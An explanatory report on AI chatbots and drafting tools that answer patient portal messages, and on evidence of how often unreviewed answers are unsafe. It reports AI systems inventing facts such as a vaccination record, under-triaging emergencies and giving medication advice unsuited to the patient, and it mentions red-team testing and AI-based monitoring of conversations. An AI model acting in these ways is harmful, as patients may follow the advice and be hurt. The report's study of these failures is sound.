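# Should generative AI send medical recommendations to patients without clinician review?

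## What does it mean for AI to advise patients in a medical office's name?

Generative AI is software that writes new text in reply to a prompt. In medicine it is almost always a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Since 2023, hospitals and clinics have used these models to write replies to messages sent through patient portals, the secure websites and apps where people see their records and write to their care team. In most organisations, a clinician reads each reply before it goes out. Whether a clinician must always read replies that contain medical advice is an open policy question.

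Suppose a 68-year-old man started a blood-pressure tablet nine days ago. On a Friday evening he messages his doctor's office through the portal to say that he gets dizzy when he stands up and to ask whether he should stop taking it. General advice is easy to find. The British Heart Foundation's *Blood pressure medicine side effects* suggests lying down until the dizziness passes, getting up slowly and drinking plenty of water. It also warns against stopping the medicine without talking to a doctor, because blood pressure could climb to a dangerous level. The American Heart Association's *What Is High Blood Pressure Medicine* (2020) gives the same warning and adds that a clinician can look for a drug or dose that suits the patient better. But what this man should do tomorrow morning depends on how far his pressure drops when he stands, whether he has fallen and what else he takes.

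### Three ways to handle his message

If a clinician must review messages before delivery, the AI's draft waits until a nurse or doctor opens it, perhaps on Monday. The clinician compares it with the chart, edits or discards it, and sends a reply. The man may wait all weekend for an answer, but a mistake in the draft reaches him only if the clinician fails to catch it.

When clinicians review messages after delivery, the patient gets his reply within about a minute on Friday night, and a clinician looks at it later. Some offices might check every message, while others might check only a sample, and then nobody may ever look at his. If the reply told him to skip the tablets until someone calls, he will have skipped two or three by the time a clinician notices. The later check still helps because the office can call him and correct the system's instructions before the next patient asks, but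 by then he has already missed Saturday's doses.

For policy purposes, an unreviewed message is any AI message that reaches the patient before a clinician has read it. This includes a reply sent on Friday night that a clinician checks on Monday. When nobody ever checks a message, the office learns of a mistake only if the patient writes again, mentions it at the next visit or goes to an emergency department.

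### How the software composes a reply

A large language model contains billions of numbers, which its developers adjust by running it over an enormous body of text until it becomes good at continuing text. It calculates which words are likely to follow the text so far, adds a word or part of one, and repeats. Other software has to put a patient's message into a form the model can continue.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-week pilot at Stanford in the summer of 2023 in which AI drafted replies for clinicians. One model sorted each incoming message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. The category determined the prompt, which included the patient's message, selected items from the record (such as name, age, department and allergies) and the last clinic note. A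 second, stronger model, GPT-4, then wrote the draft. The clinician saw the draft next to the message and could start from it or from a blank reply. The system skipped messages in languages other than English, messages with attachments and messages that someone else had sent on the patient's behalf.

The prompt also contains the organisation's instructions, which can change the output a good deal. In *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used a ChatGPT model to rewrite 5,000 answers that doctors had given to patients' questions on an online platform. They told the model to imagine it was a primary care doctor, because otherwise it might decline to answer medical questions. An office could just as easily instruct a model to keep to two paragraphs or never to mention a dose.

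In a system like Stanford's, the dizzy man's message would presumably be classified under medications. Beyond its training, the model would then have only the contents of the prompt to work from. *What Can I Do About Dizziness That Comes With My Blood Pressure*, from ABC News, includes a doctor's explanation that doctors often need two blood-pressure readings before they adjust the medicine, one taken lying down and another after three to five minutes of standing. The prompt would likely lack these readings, and it can't contain them if the man has never taken them. A nurse would probably ask for them. A model might too, if its instructions or training lead it to, but the system will produce a finished-sounding reply with or without them.

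A fluent reply can be false. Futurism, relaying a New York Times report, described a draft at UNC Health in North Carolina that reassured a patient she had received a hepatitis B vaccine, although the software had no access to her vaccination records. Such an invention is usually called a hallucination. Other errors occur because the training text is out of date. Fox News reported that a drafting tool in Colorado kept generating text that denied the existence of a new vaccine against RSV, a respiratory virus, until staff corrected it. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody had verified ChatGPT's training data for medical accuracy.

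Omissions are harder to spot than inventions because nothing on the page looks wrong. A reply that tells the man to drink water and stand up slowly may be correct in every sentence and still leave out that he should get help at once if he faints. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, made the related point that clinicians have to be there to add instructions for the patient, in work TechTarget covered in *Gen AI patient portal messages OK, but need human review*. Drafts can also include too much. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of a working portal in which the drafts added extraneous details as well as errors. Individual cases like the vaccine draft don't show how often any of this happens, so it has to be measured.

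### What counts as advice

Liu and colleagues also published ten messages from the patient portal of Vanderbilt University Medical Center, reworded for privacy, with the replies clinicians had sent. One closely resembles the opening case. A patient taking lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, had had a dry cough for three weeks and asked whether the drug could be the cause. The office told the patient to stop the lisinopril and take 50 mg of losartan daily instead.

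That reply is a recommendation because it tells a particular patient what to do, or not to do, about their health. It appears to contradict the leaflets' advice not to stop, but the leaflets address people who have not yet consulted anyone, and this reply was the consultation. General knowledge therefore does not settle what to tell a particular patient. A system that repeated the leaflet would have left this patient coughing, while one that copied the clinician would have been changing a prescription. Advice to do nothing is also a recommendation, as when another of the Vanderbilt patients, still coughing weeks after a cold, was told that no testing was needed for now.

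The same reply explained that a lingering cough is typical after a respiratory infection because the airways are still irritated. This is clinical interpretation, an explanation of what a patient's symptoms, results or medicines mean for that patient. It can easily become a recommendation. If the office tells the dizzy man that his symptom is a common and harmless effect of the tablet, he will reasonably conclude that he should keep taking it, even if the message doesn't say so. A rule that covered only explicit instructions would miss much of what patients act on.

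An administrative task, such as rescheduling an appointment or explaining a bill, requires no judgement about the patient's health. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) cites earlier research in which more than 30% of patient-initiated messages were administrative. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which physicians editing AI drafts spent the most time per message on clinical interpretation, but the most time in total on scheduling because there were so many scheduling edits. A message's label does not reliably show what it contains. At a large Californian medical group, a message that a patient had filed as a medication refill might mention chest pain, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *22 hours to 5*.

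### Accuracy, checking and the name on the message

Whether an AI reply is accurate, whether a human checks it, and whose name is on it are separate questions, though people who argue about AI replies often conflate them. Euronews, in *How are new AI tools being used in doctors offices* (2024), reported that a Colorado patient with a runny nose received an AI-generated message saying the cause could be a leak of brain fluid, which it was not. A nurse was supposed to review the draft before it went out, but failed to proofread it carefully and sent it by mistake. An AI reply that nobody has checked can also be sound, but that is little evidence that the office's next one will be.

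The name on a message matters because it affects how the patient takes the words. UC San Diego Health, one of the first users of AI drafts, decided after some internal debate to tell patients about them. Its notice, quoted in *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* (Becker's Hospital Review), states that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" a named physician. According to *That message from your doctor?* (The New York Times, 2024), officials at several other systems acknowledged that they did not disclose AI-generated content at all. Disclosure does seem to change patients' reactions somewhat. *AI-Written Doctor's Notes?* (2025) describes an experiment in which patients tended to prefer messages written by AI to those written by a human doctor. The preference shrank but did not disappear when they knew AI had written the messages.

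A message can be honestly labelled and liked by patients and still be wrong or unsafe. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) points to emerging evidence that patients may mistake a model's confident tone for factual accuracy and so follow incomplete or wrong guidance. An office's name plausibly strengthens that effect. The man with the dizziness wrote to people who prescribed his tablet and hold his chart, so he has some reason to think that one of them vouches for the answer. He would have no such reason with a consumer chatbot, which he would be using outside any treatment relationship.

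### How the question arose

Patients began writing to their doctors far more often during the COVID-19 pandemic and have continued to do so. AJMC reports on an analysis of about 8 billion encounters recorded in software from Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health records. Between 2020 and 2025, messages from patients rose 153%, from 0.99 to 2.50 per active patient per year. Among patients who sent any messages, the yearly number rose from 2.2 to 5.4. The messages did not replace appointments, as office visits also rose by 17% over the same years. NYU Langone Health, whose researchers led the study, describes the result in *Digital health tools are reshaping healthcare* as a new layer of work on top of the existing one. Liu and colleagues put the load on a typical primary care physician at about 150 inbox messages and an hour and a half a day.

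In April 2023, Microsoft and Epic announced that they would build OpenAI's models into Epic's record software (Microsoft, 2023). One of the first uses was automatically drafting replies to messages, and UC San Diego Health, UW Health in Wisconsin and Stanford Health Care were among the first to deploy it. The companies did not promise in the announcement that a clinician would read each draft. However, a footnote states that Microsoft's AI service is not intended to replace a treating professional's judgement and that users are responsible for complying with regulations.

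Health systems themselves have promised clinician review. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why UC San Diego Health is piloting Epic, Microsoft's AI integration*, UC San Diego's chief medical officer, Christopher Longhurst, said clinicians would review every response before it went to a patient. He said in UC San Diego Today's *Introducing Dr. Chatbot* that review was needed because the model could produce inaccurate answers and medicine is a high-risk setting. Scripps Health also required a provider to review each draft for accuracy and appropriateness, according to *Scripps Tests New AI Tool for Physician-Patient Communications*. In St. Louis, WashU and its partner BJC HealthCare, whose clinicians receive more than 5 million portal messages a year, assure patients that the AI never sends them anything directly.

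The use of AI to draft messages to patients spread fast. By September 2024, about 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems were using Epic's drafting feature, according to The New York Times. Most organisations still require a clinician to review the draft before sending it, as TechTarget notes in *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*.

The promise of clinician review limits what the technology can deliver, though. A draft written at nine on Friday evening helps nobody until a clinician opens it. In the Stanford pilot, Garcia and colleagues found that clinicians reported less strain and exhaustion, but they started from the AI's draft only about 20% of the time when one was available, and the time they spent on replies did not fall. An organisation that wanted quick answers at night, or fewer clinician hours in the inbox, would have an obvious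 reason to ask whether a clinician needs to read every message before it is sent.

### The policy question and the main answers

The question is whether a healthcare organisation should allow generative AI to send a patient a recommendation or clinical interpretation in the organisation's name before a licensed clinician has read that particular message. It does not cover purely administrative replies or what people ask a consumer chatbot at home.

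One answer is that AI may draft clinical advice, but a clinician must read every piece of it before it goes out. The Mass General Brigham researchers accept AI drafts on that condition. So did nearly all of the 40 patients whose interviews TechTarget describes in *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages*. This was a small set of interviews at one academic centre, and it is evidence of what patients expect rather than of what is safe.

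Another possibility is that AI may answer some messages alone but not others, depending on the risk. Dullabh and colleagues would let AI work by itself when it puts a clinician's own recommendation into plain language or helps a patient record symptoms of a minor problem. They would require a clinician's sign-off where, for instance, a patient has several conditions whose guidelines may conflict. Patients seem to draw a similar distinction. TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?* reports a survey of 1,185 patients in which 57.4% preferred a faster AI reply on logistical matters, while 63.1% were willing to wait for a clinician on medical ones. The survey counted prescription refills as logistical, although patients sometimes raise medical concerns in refill requests.

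The remaining answer is yes, but only after a period in which clinicians read every reply before it is sent. The organisation would drop this requirement once the AI's results were good enough. It would still have to decide whether to judge those results against a fixed limit on harmful errors or against the reply the man would otherwise have had from a tired clinician on Monday.

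## What do health systems already let AI tell patients, and how do they check it?

By late 2026, American health systems were using AI to answer patients in several ways. In most systems, a model drafted a reply and a clinician sent it. In some, a program questioned the patient before a doctor took over. A few had put a chatbot in the patient portal that used the patient's record to answer immediately, without a clinician's involvement. *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role* (Palmer, 2026) describes these chatbots as an attempt to win back conversations that patients now have with ChatGPT and its rivals.

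### Drafts that wait for a clinician

BJC HealthCare and WashU are among the more cautious health systems, and tell patients that the AI never sends a message itself. Ochsner Health, in Louisiana, also requires a clinician to review each draft, and it times the review. If a nurse approves a four-paragraph draft two seconds after opening it, Ochsner can tell from the timing that she didn't read it. But a slow approval could mean either careful reading or an interruption.

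Researchers have not yet dropped the requirement for human review, even with better models. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. Epic's drafting tool wrote one set of replies, and two models managed by the institution wrote the others. The clinicians rated the institution's models higher for overall quality and thought their drafts would need less editing. The gap was widest in completeness and empathy and narrower in correctness. But the ratings varied, some clinicians had concerns about particular recommendations, and the researchers concluded that a human still had to review replies before they went to patients. The study was small and used selected messages that each needed only a single reply, so it provides little evidence about how often a draft would be dangerous.

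Mass General Brigham's Care Connect program brings the doctor in at a different point, after an AI agent has interviewed the patient. KFF Health News' *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* follows Tammy MacDonald, who had called ten practices without finding a new doctor after hers died. She spent about ten minutes telling the agent why she wanted to see a physician. It then sent a summary to a primary care doctor, who could see her by video a day or two later. For common complaints such as colds, rashes and sprains, the agent also sends the doctor a suggested diagnosis and treatment plan. Twelve physicians work with the AI remotely, and patients can get help at any hour.

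This is a stronger check than glancing at a draft, because the doctor can question the patient and notice what the AI's questions left out. It also takes a doctor's time for every patient. The doctor's role varies, however. When MacDonald went online to book an appointment for travel vaccines, she dealt only with the chatbot before she arrived at the travel clinic.

### Help with writing the question

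Vanderbilt University Medical Center's AI assistant helps patients write better questions in their messages, but it doesn't work on the replies or give advice. TechTarget's *As AI chatbot trend grows, health systems choose to shape it* lists help with portal messages among the main designs health systems have adopted, along with in-house versions of ChatGPT and chatbots bought from a health-record software vendor.

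A tool of this kind might prompt the man who gets dizzy on his new medication to add what else he takes, whether he has fallen, and any home blood-pressure readings. A drafting system would have lacked most of this information. With those details, the nurse who opens his message on Monday could answer it at once instead of writing back to ask for them. A badly chosen prompt does little harm, because she can still ask for whatever is missing.

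The patient still waits until Monday. A ban on advice is also hard to keep in the most urgent cases. If he types that he has fainted twice since lunch, he should see a message telling him to get help now, which is a recommendation.

### PatientGPT's two modes

Hartford HealthCare, a health system in Connecticut, went much further in March 2026. It released a test version of PatientGPT, a chatbot made by K Health, an AI company in which Hartford owns a stake. The sellers, Hartford HealthCare and K Health (2026), said in their announcement that patients could use it to understand lab results, ask health questions in the context of their own record, identify possible interactions between their medicines, and connect to a virtual visit. Patients reach the chatbot by logging in to the portal, which gives the software access to their history, medicines and past visits. *Is Patient-Facing AI a Trusted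 Source of Information for Patients?* (Cheney, 2026) gives the example of a question about diet, which has a different answer for someone with diabetes.

PatientGPT has two modes, according to Palmer. In one, it answers general medical questions from a large knowledge base and sometimes adds information about the patient. For example, someone who asks about gut pain while taking Mounjaro, a weight-loss drug, gets an answer that refers to their prescription.

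If the patient asks about their own symptoms, the chatbot switches to "medical intake". It still converses, but its questions now also follow clinical flowcharts, in which the same answers lead to the same next step. Its tone becomes noticeably more brusque. Once it has enough information, it directs the patient to an emergency room, urgent care, Hartford's round-the-clock telehealth service or their own primary care provider. After calling for urgent or emergency care, it answers no further questions. About a third of the conversations in Hartford's early testing involved patients' own symptoms.

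The flowcharts make the intake mode more predictable than free conversation, and the refusal stops a frightened patient from talking the chatbot into milder advice. But the protection depends on the software detecting when to switch modes. "Can blood-pressure tablets make you dizzy?" looks like a general question, but the man asking it may be dizzy at that moment. The Mounjaro example is already borderline, because a patient who asks about gut pain on a drug they take very likely has gut pain.

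### Who reads the conversations

During the pilot, a clinician monitored every conversation, but Hartford planned to reduce that monitoring with the wider launch in April 2026. K Health's founder, Ran Shaul, told Palmer that clinicians would review about 20 randomly chosen conversations a day, while a separate AI agent would review every conversation. Hartford also planned to study each batch of about 1,000 conversations and report to its AI governance board after every 500 to 1,000.

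Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake. Clinicians who read 20 random conversations a day would come across such a mistake about once every 50 days. If patients started 500 conversations a day, about 25 dangerous mistakes would have reached them in that time. These figures are invented for illustration, but at that volume clinicians would see only about one in 25 dangerous mistakes, whatever the error rate. The sample lets Hartford estimate how well the chatbot is doing, but it protects very few individual patients.

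Most of the protection therefore has to come from the AI reviewer, which Hartford HealthCare and K Health describe as a set of independent agents that assess responses against clinical guidance loaded in advance. This could work well for an answer that contradicts the guidance. It seems less suited to an omission, as when the chatbot never asks about fainting and the patient never mentions it. It is also unclear from the published descriptions whether the reviewer can hold back an answer or only flag it afterwards. If it can only flag answers, a human would have to act on the flag before the man with the dizziness skips his next tablet.

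According to Fierce Healthcare's *Hartford HealthCare, K Health launch PatientGPT*, Hartford's clinicians can also open summaries of the chats, and patients can paste a summary into a message to their doctor. The summaries should help at the next appointment, but they are a weak safety check because nobody has to open them, and if the software missed a symptom in the chat, it may well leave it out of the summary too.

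### How Hartford tested it

Padmanabhan Premkumar, president of Hartford's medical group, told Cheney that the organisation had analysed 200 patient interactions for quality and safety and had conducted two studies under an institutional review board. Such a board oversees research to protect the people who take part, and its approval doesn't mean that the product passed the studies. Cheney describes the validation as rigorous, on Premkumar's word, but does not identify who rated the 200 interactions or what the raters would have counted as a failure. Both details affect what the result means, because a doctor who looks up each patient's chart will find mistakes that a reader of the transcript alone would miss, and a study that counts only wrong statements as failures will pass a reply that leaves out the warning about fainting.

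Hartford also red-teamed the chatbot, meaning that testers deliberately tried to make it fail, and published the results as a preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed. Palmer reports that the chatbot made errors in high-risk scenarios. It advised less urgent care than patients with urgent symptoms needed, misdirected patients who should have gone to a human clinician, and invented clinical context.

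A failure rate from this kind of exercise is easy to misread. Adam Rodman, an internist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Palmer that a very low rate would mean the testers weren't trying hard enough. He also said the rate is hard to evaluate without knowing which scenarios the testers used, which Hartford's study did not specify. Ordinary patients might fare better than the red team did, since most of them aren't trying to make the system fail, but they might also fare worse. Laurah Turner, who works on AI in medical education at the University of Cincinnati, expects real patients to be messier and less likely to seek more urgent care on their own.

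The best evidence on ordinary patients is the pilot in March, which covered 400 real conversations. Shaul said it revealed no apparent safety issues and concluded, "We think we passed the test." AI researchers who spoke to Palmer doubted that 400 conversations were enough, and the statistics support their doubt. If one conversation in 134 contained a dangerous mistake, the chance of finding none in 400 would be (1 − 1/134)^400, or about 5%. Finding none in 400 therefore makes error rates above one in 134 unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one in 200 or one in 500.

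Only some of the pilot's conversations were about symptoms, where a mistake is most likely to hurt someone. If they made up a third of the pilot, as in the early testing, there were about 133 of them, and finding no mistakes in 133 conversations rules out only error rates above roughly one in 45. Both calculations assume that the clinicians who monitored the pilot noticed every mistake. This is thin evidence for a chatbot that Hartford was about to offer to tens of thousands of patients.

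It is not clear how quickly the numbers grew after that. In May, a month after Palmer reported the larger launch, the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* still described the program as a pilot with nearly 400 conversations. The association drew on an earlier interview with Hartford's chief executive, which may explain the discrepancy.

Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer at Mount Sinai in New York, thinks health systems need chatbots like these. He told Palmer that safety tests should come first, then tests of whether the tool works, and then randomised trials. Hartford's published work belongs to the safety stage. In Palmer's assessment, it is largely unknown whether such chatbots benefit patients.

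Other health systems adopted the product within months. In July, Pennic (2026), in *Novant Health Partners with K Health*, reported that Novant was adding PatientGPT to its portal across the Carolinas, along with 24-hour virtual primary care. Atlantic Health followed in August with an "AI digital front door" that offers personalised guidance and same-day virtual visits (Pennic, 2026, *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart*). Hartford's tests are relevant to both systems, but they don't establish how well the product will work in either. The right next step for a patient depends partly on which clinics are nearby and open, and on how complete the local records are. A chatbot trained to send people to Hartford's telehealth service has to be reconfigured for use elsewhere.

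### Ask Emmie and what the care team can see

Epic's chatbot may eventually reach more people than K Health's because it is part of MyChart, the portal millions of patients already use. Epic launched an assistant called Emmie in August 2025 to help with appointments and bills. In March 2026, it unveiled Ask Emmie, which adds conversation about health. In TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*, Trevor Berceau, a research and development director at Epic, said it should answer patients' questions about their charts, their own or their children's symptoms, and general wellness.

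The chatbot can also let users join the queue for a video visit without leaving the chat, as in the example of a father who describes his son's pink eye. According to TechTarget's account of this example, the chatbot confirms the diagnosis and suggests seeing a doctor. If so, it interprets symptoms and recommends care before any clinician is involved, although the video visit could correct a mistake soon afterwards.

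The early deployments were very small. In April 2026, Sutter Health in California had a test group of fewer than 100 people, who could ask about general wellness and their own medical history. Reid Health, which serves Indiana and Ohio, had just turned on the chatbot for a small group of employees. Palmer reports that Reid started with a feature that lets people ask about results and trends in their record, planned to add one that explains radiology results, and hoped to offer both to all its patients by mid-June. Its chief digital officer, Muhammad Siddiqui, said at the time that he didn't "really have any data."

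Berceau of Epic, the chatbot's vendor, told TechTarget that basing answers on the chart made "a pretty big difference" to accuracy and safety, but he gave no figures. Epic had also built an automated set of tests, and its developers had tried to make the chatbot do things it was not meant to do.

Ask Emmie differed most from PatientGPT in how much humans checked it. In the version Epic had released by April 2026, care teams could not see the transcripts. Berceau said this was for privacy, because some patients ask a chatbot about a symptom that embarrasses them and might stop if they knew their doctor would read the exchange. He also saw a benefit to sharing transcripts, because a doctor who knew what a patient had asked could have a better conversation at the next visit. He said Epic was still looking for the right balance.

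The privacy argument is reasonable, but hiding the conversations from clinicians makes care less safe. Suppose the dizzy man asks the chatbot on Friday night and it tells him to keep taking his tablets. On Monday the nurse who knows his case won't know about this unless he mentions it, so she can't correct the advice. If he calls to say he feels worse, she may not realise that he has been following instructions that seemed to come from her own office. Epic or the hospital could still have other staff check conversations for quality, which would help improve the software but wouldn't inform the people treating him.

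### Amazon's assistant

In January 2026, Amazon launched an assistant called Health AI for patients of One Medical, the chain of primary care clinics it owns. Palmer counts it among the chatbots that digital health companies use as an entry point to their products. She reports that in March Amazon opened the assistant to people who were not One Medical patients and offered free telehealth appointments as an incentive to try it.

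That expansion blurs the distinction between a medical office's chatbot and a consumer one. For One Medical patients, the assistant is part of their clinic's service, but newcomers are using a consumer chatbot linked to a clinic, at least until their first appointment. Hartford also planned a version of PatientGPT that would let new patients sign up for primary care.

### How the organisations describe these tools

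Hartford's official position is that PatientGPT "does not diagnose, prescribe treatment, or operate autonomously" (Hartford Courant, *Your lab results could soon be explained by AI*, 2026). Each claim may be defensible, but together they make the chatbot sound more limited than it is.

A chatbot can avoid diagnosing, or naming a patient's condition, and still tell patients a great deal about their health. The American Hospital Association's list of what PatientGPT does begins with interpreting lab results in plain language. If a man on a blood-pressure drug has a potassium result slightly above the normal range, he wants to know whether it matters, and any useful answer is a clinical interpretation. The intake mode goes further and makes recommendations, such as going to the emergency room or booking a visit with a primary care provider. A patient told to book a visit could be seriously harmed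 if the chatbot has misjudged the symptoms. Hartford's red team found this kind of error, called under-triage, which can happen without the chatbot diagnosing or prescribing anything.

The claim about autonomy was easier to defend in March, when Hartford made it about a test version with a clinician monitoring every conversation. Once clinicians read only about 20 conversations a day, most patients would receive answers that no human had seen and perhaps none ever would. Hartford's statement says the tool is designed to hand patients over to clinicians "whenever ambiguity or risk persists". Hartford might argue that this keeps the chatbot from being autonomous, but the software itself judges whether any risk persists. If it wrongly classified the dizziness as harmless, nothing would prompt a handover, and the man would have no reason to ask for one.

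Turner asked Palmer how the hospital would find out about a patient whom the chatbot under-triages and the reviewing AI never flags, and whether the patient could report the error. Premkumar acknowledged that using AI for clinical tasks carries risk, but said patients already face risks in the present system and argued that they are better off with a health system they trust than with "a random chatbot". He may be right about that, but Hartford would still need a way to find the patients Turner described.

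## How often is an unreviewed answer unsafe?

Estimates of how often AI gives patients unsafe advice range from about 5% to 52%. The studies tested different models on different kinds of questions and defined "unsafe" differently. None followed a large number of AI-written messages that a medical office had sent to real patients without clinician review. The studies are therefore better evidence of how AI answers fail than of how many of an office's unreviewed messages would be dangerous.

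### Drafts for simulated cancer patients

One of the earliest estimates comes from a 2023 experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, described in *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 generated 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a question about a symptom, and an oncologist edited the cases to make them realistic. GPT-4 then answered the questions. Six radiation oncologists assessed the answers without knowing who had written them. Each of 56 answers had two assessors and the other 44 had one each, for a total of 156 assessments.

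The oncologists considered the draft safe in 82.1% of assessments and fit to send unedited in 58.3%, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital's parent organisation. In 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1%), they thought sending the draft unedited risked severe harm, and in one (0.6%), death. Because these are shares of assessments, a bad draft that two doctors read could count twice. With so few cases, the true rate of severe risk could easily be anywhere from about 4% to 12%.

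Chen and colleagues found that most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or didn't make the urgency clear. Errors of medical knowledge were less often to blame. GPT-4's drafts averaged 169 words, while the oncologists' own replies to the same patients averaged 34. The drafts contained more education, self-care advice and contingency plans, but were less likely to include advice to come in, whether urgently or not.

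The experiment's estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Developers have replaced GPT-4 several times, and people in cancer treatment probably have more dangerous symptoms than the average person who writes to a family doctor. But later work has repeatedly found the same type of error.

### Chatbots answering bare questions

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) evaluates chatbot answers to 222 questions on primary care topics. In late 2024, the researchers typed each question, with no other information, into the public versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3. The questions came from common web searches, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" The researchers picked only questions that asked for advice, since a patient is more likely to act on the answer. Physicians judged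 the 888 responses, one physician per response, without knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

The physicians called an answer problematic if it fell below what a board-certified doctor in that specialty would have written. The rate of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude (48 of 222) to 43.2% for Llama (96 of 222). They called an answer unsafe if anything in it could harm a patient who acted on it, even if that harm was unlikely for most people who ask. Claude had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, at 5.0%, while Llama had 13.1% and GPT-4o 13.5%.

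Some of the errors were clearly dangerous. More than one chatbot suggested giving water to infants, which can kill a young baby. Other answers were dangerous only for some patients. When asked how to lower blood pressure quickly, Gemini recommended potassium-rich foods, which is ordinary advice for many people but could stop the heart of someone with kidney disease or on certain medicines. The most common fault was failing to ask for more information. The chatbots almost always answered immediately, and the physicians marked this as a fault only if it made the answer worse. For example, all four gave problematic answers to a question about bleeding in pregnancy, where the right advice depends on how many weeks pregnant the woman is.

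A medical office's system would do better on some of these questions because the record contains the baby's age or the patient's kidney function. Draelos and colleagues also calculate that even a 5% rate would mean over 2 million unsafe answers a month across the United States. The estimate depends on people's questions to chatbots being as risky as those in the test, which left out questions that only sought information.

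### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

The 52% figure comes from a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbot on 60 patient descriptions, each in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses. The versions varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms. Three physicians rated the urgency of each case on a four-step scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. In 64 responses the patient needed the emergency department, and in 33 of those (52%) the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead.

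The 64 responses came from only four descriptions of two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin), so they don't show that the chatbot misses half of all emergencies. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The chatbot missed no emergencies in a further 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta.

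The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies but had trouble when the danger lay in how the illness was developing. In the asthma case, it noted a blood gas result that suggested the patient was starting to breathe too weakly, but discounted it partly because he could still speak in full sentences. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the lead researcher, Ashwin Ramaswamy, describing the same pattern, in which the explanation contained the warning signs but the advice was to wait.

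OpenAI welcomed independent research but objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and said it continually updates the model, according to Pulse Today. The objection has some merit, because the researchers required the chatbot to pick one of four letters and told it not to ask questions, whereas a real user would get a few paragraphs and could reply.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the evaluation format affects the results. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they ran the same 60 cases through six leading general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergency descriptions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time (8 of 48) in the original format. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own style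 and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the patient-style messages with a letter, it was 21%.

More natural use therefore made the measured rate worse, the opposite of what OpenAI's objection implies. But every free-text miss was advice to get care the same day, which the scoring counted as one step too low. Many free-text answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if some further sign was present. In a separate experiment with an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. Both Claude models chose correctly every time in either format.

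The objection is partly right, because forcing the chatbot to answer with a letter can create a failure that a patient would never see. But it doesn't show that the free-text answers are safe. An answer that tells a patient to go to hospital if his breathing gets worse leaves him to judge his own breathing. That may work in a conversation where the chatbot asks again ten minutes later. When the answer is a single portal message on a Friday night, it works only if the patient reads to the end and judges correctly.

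### Whether the patient's record solves the problem

Health systems argue that their chatbots will be safer than consumer ones because they can read the patient's record. The closest test of this claim comes from England's National Health Service, although the software there would have advised clinicians, not patients. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, on the real records of 277 patients. The model had to find problems with the patients' medicines and recommend what to do about them, and an experienced clinician graded the results.

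The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who didn't. But it got everything right, including the remedy, for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). That share would probably be higher in an ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately included many complicated patients.

They found 178 separate failures. Only 25 (14%) were factual errors, such as a mistake about what a tablet contains. In the other 86%, the model failed to apply correct knowledge to the patient's situation. An 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and frailty had come off four heart medicines nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them. This might have been good advice for a younger patient. Another patient was taking two strengths of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, because no single tablet contains the 3.75 mg she needed. The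 model mistook this for a duplicate and recommended stopping one. In a third case, it correctly identified amitriptyline as a poor choice for a woman with cognitive impairment, but told the clinician to stop it immediately when the dose should have been reduced gradually.

A pharmacist would probably have caught these failures, but a patient who received the recommendations in a message from her own practice might well have followed them. The clinician who graded the failures judged that, if acted on without review, about 92% would have caused no harm or only mild harm, 7.5% would have caused moderate harm, one might have caused severe harm, and none was likely to be fatal. Normand and colleagues caution that severe harm may be less likely in reviews of long-term medicines than in answers to urgent questions.

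The study could overstate or understate the risk. The records contained coded entries but not the doctors' written notes, and the researchers instructed the model to be decisive. A system that had the notes and could ask questions might avoid many of these failures. But the clinician saw the model's output before judging each case, which probably made the grades too generous. The model was also inconsistent. When the researchers ran the same record through it ten times, only about 14% of patients got highly consistent results, so a good answer in testing doesn't guarantee a good answer for the next patient with the same problem.

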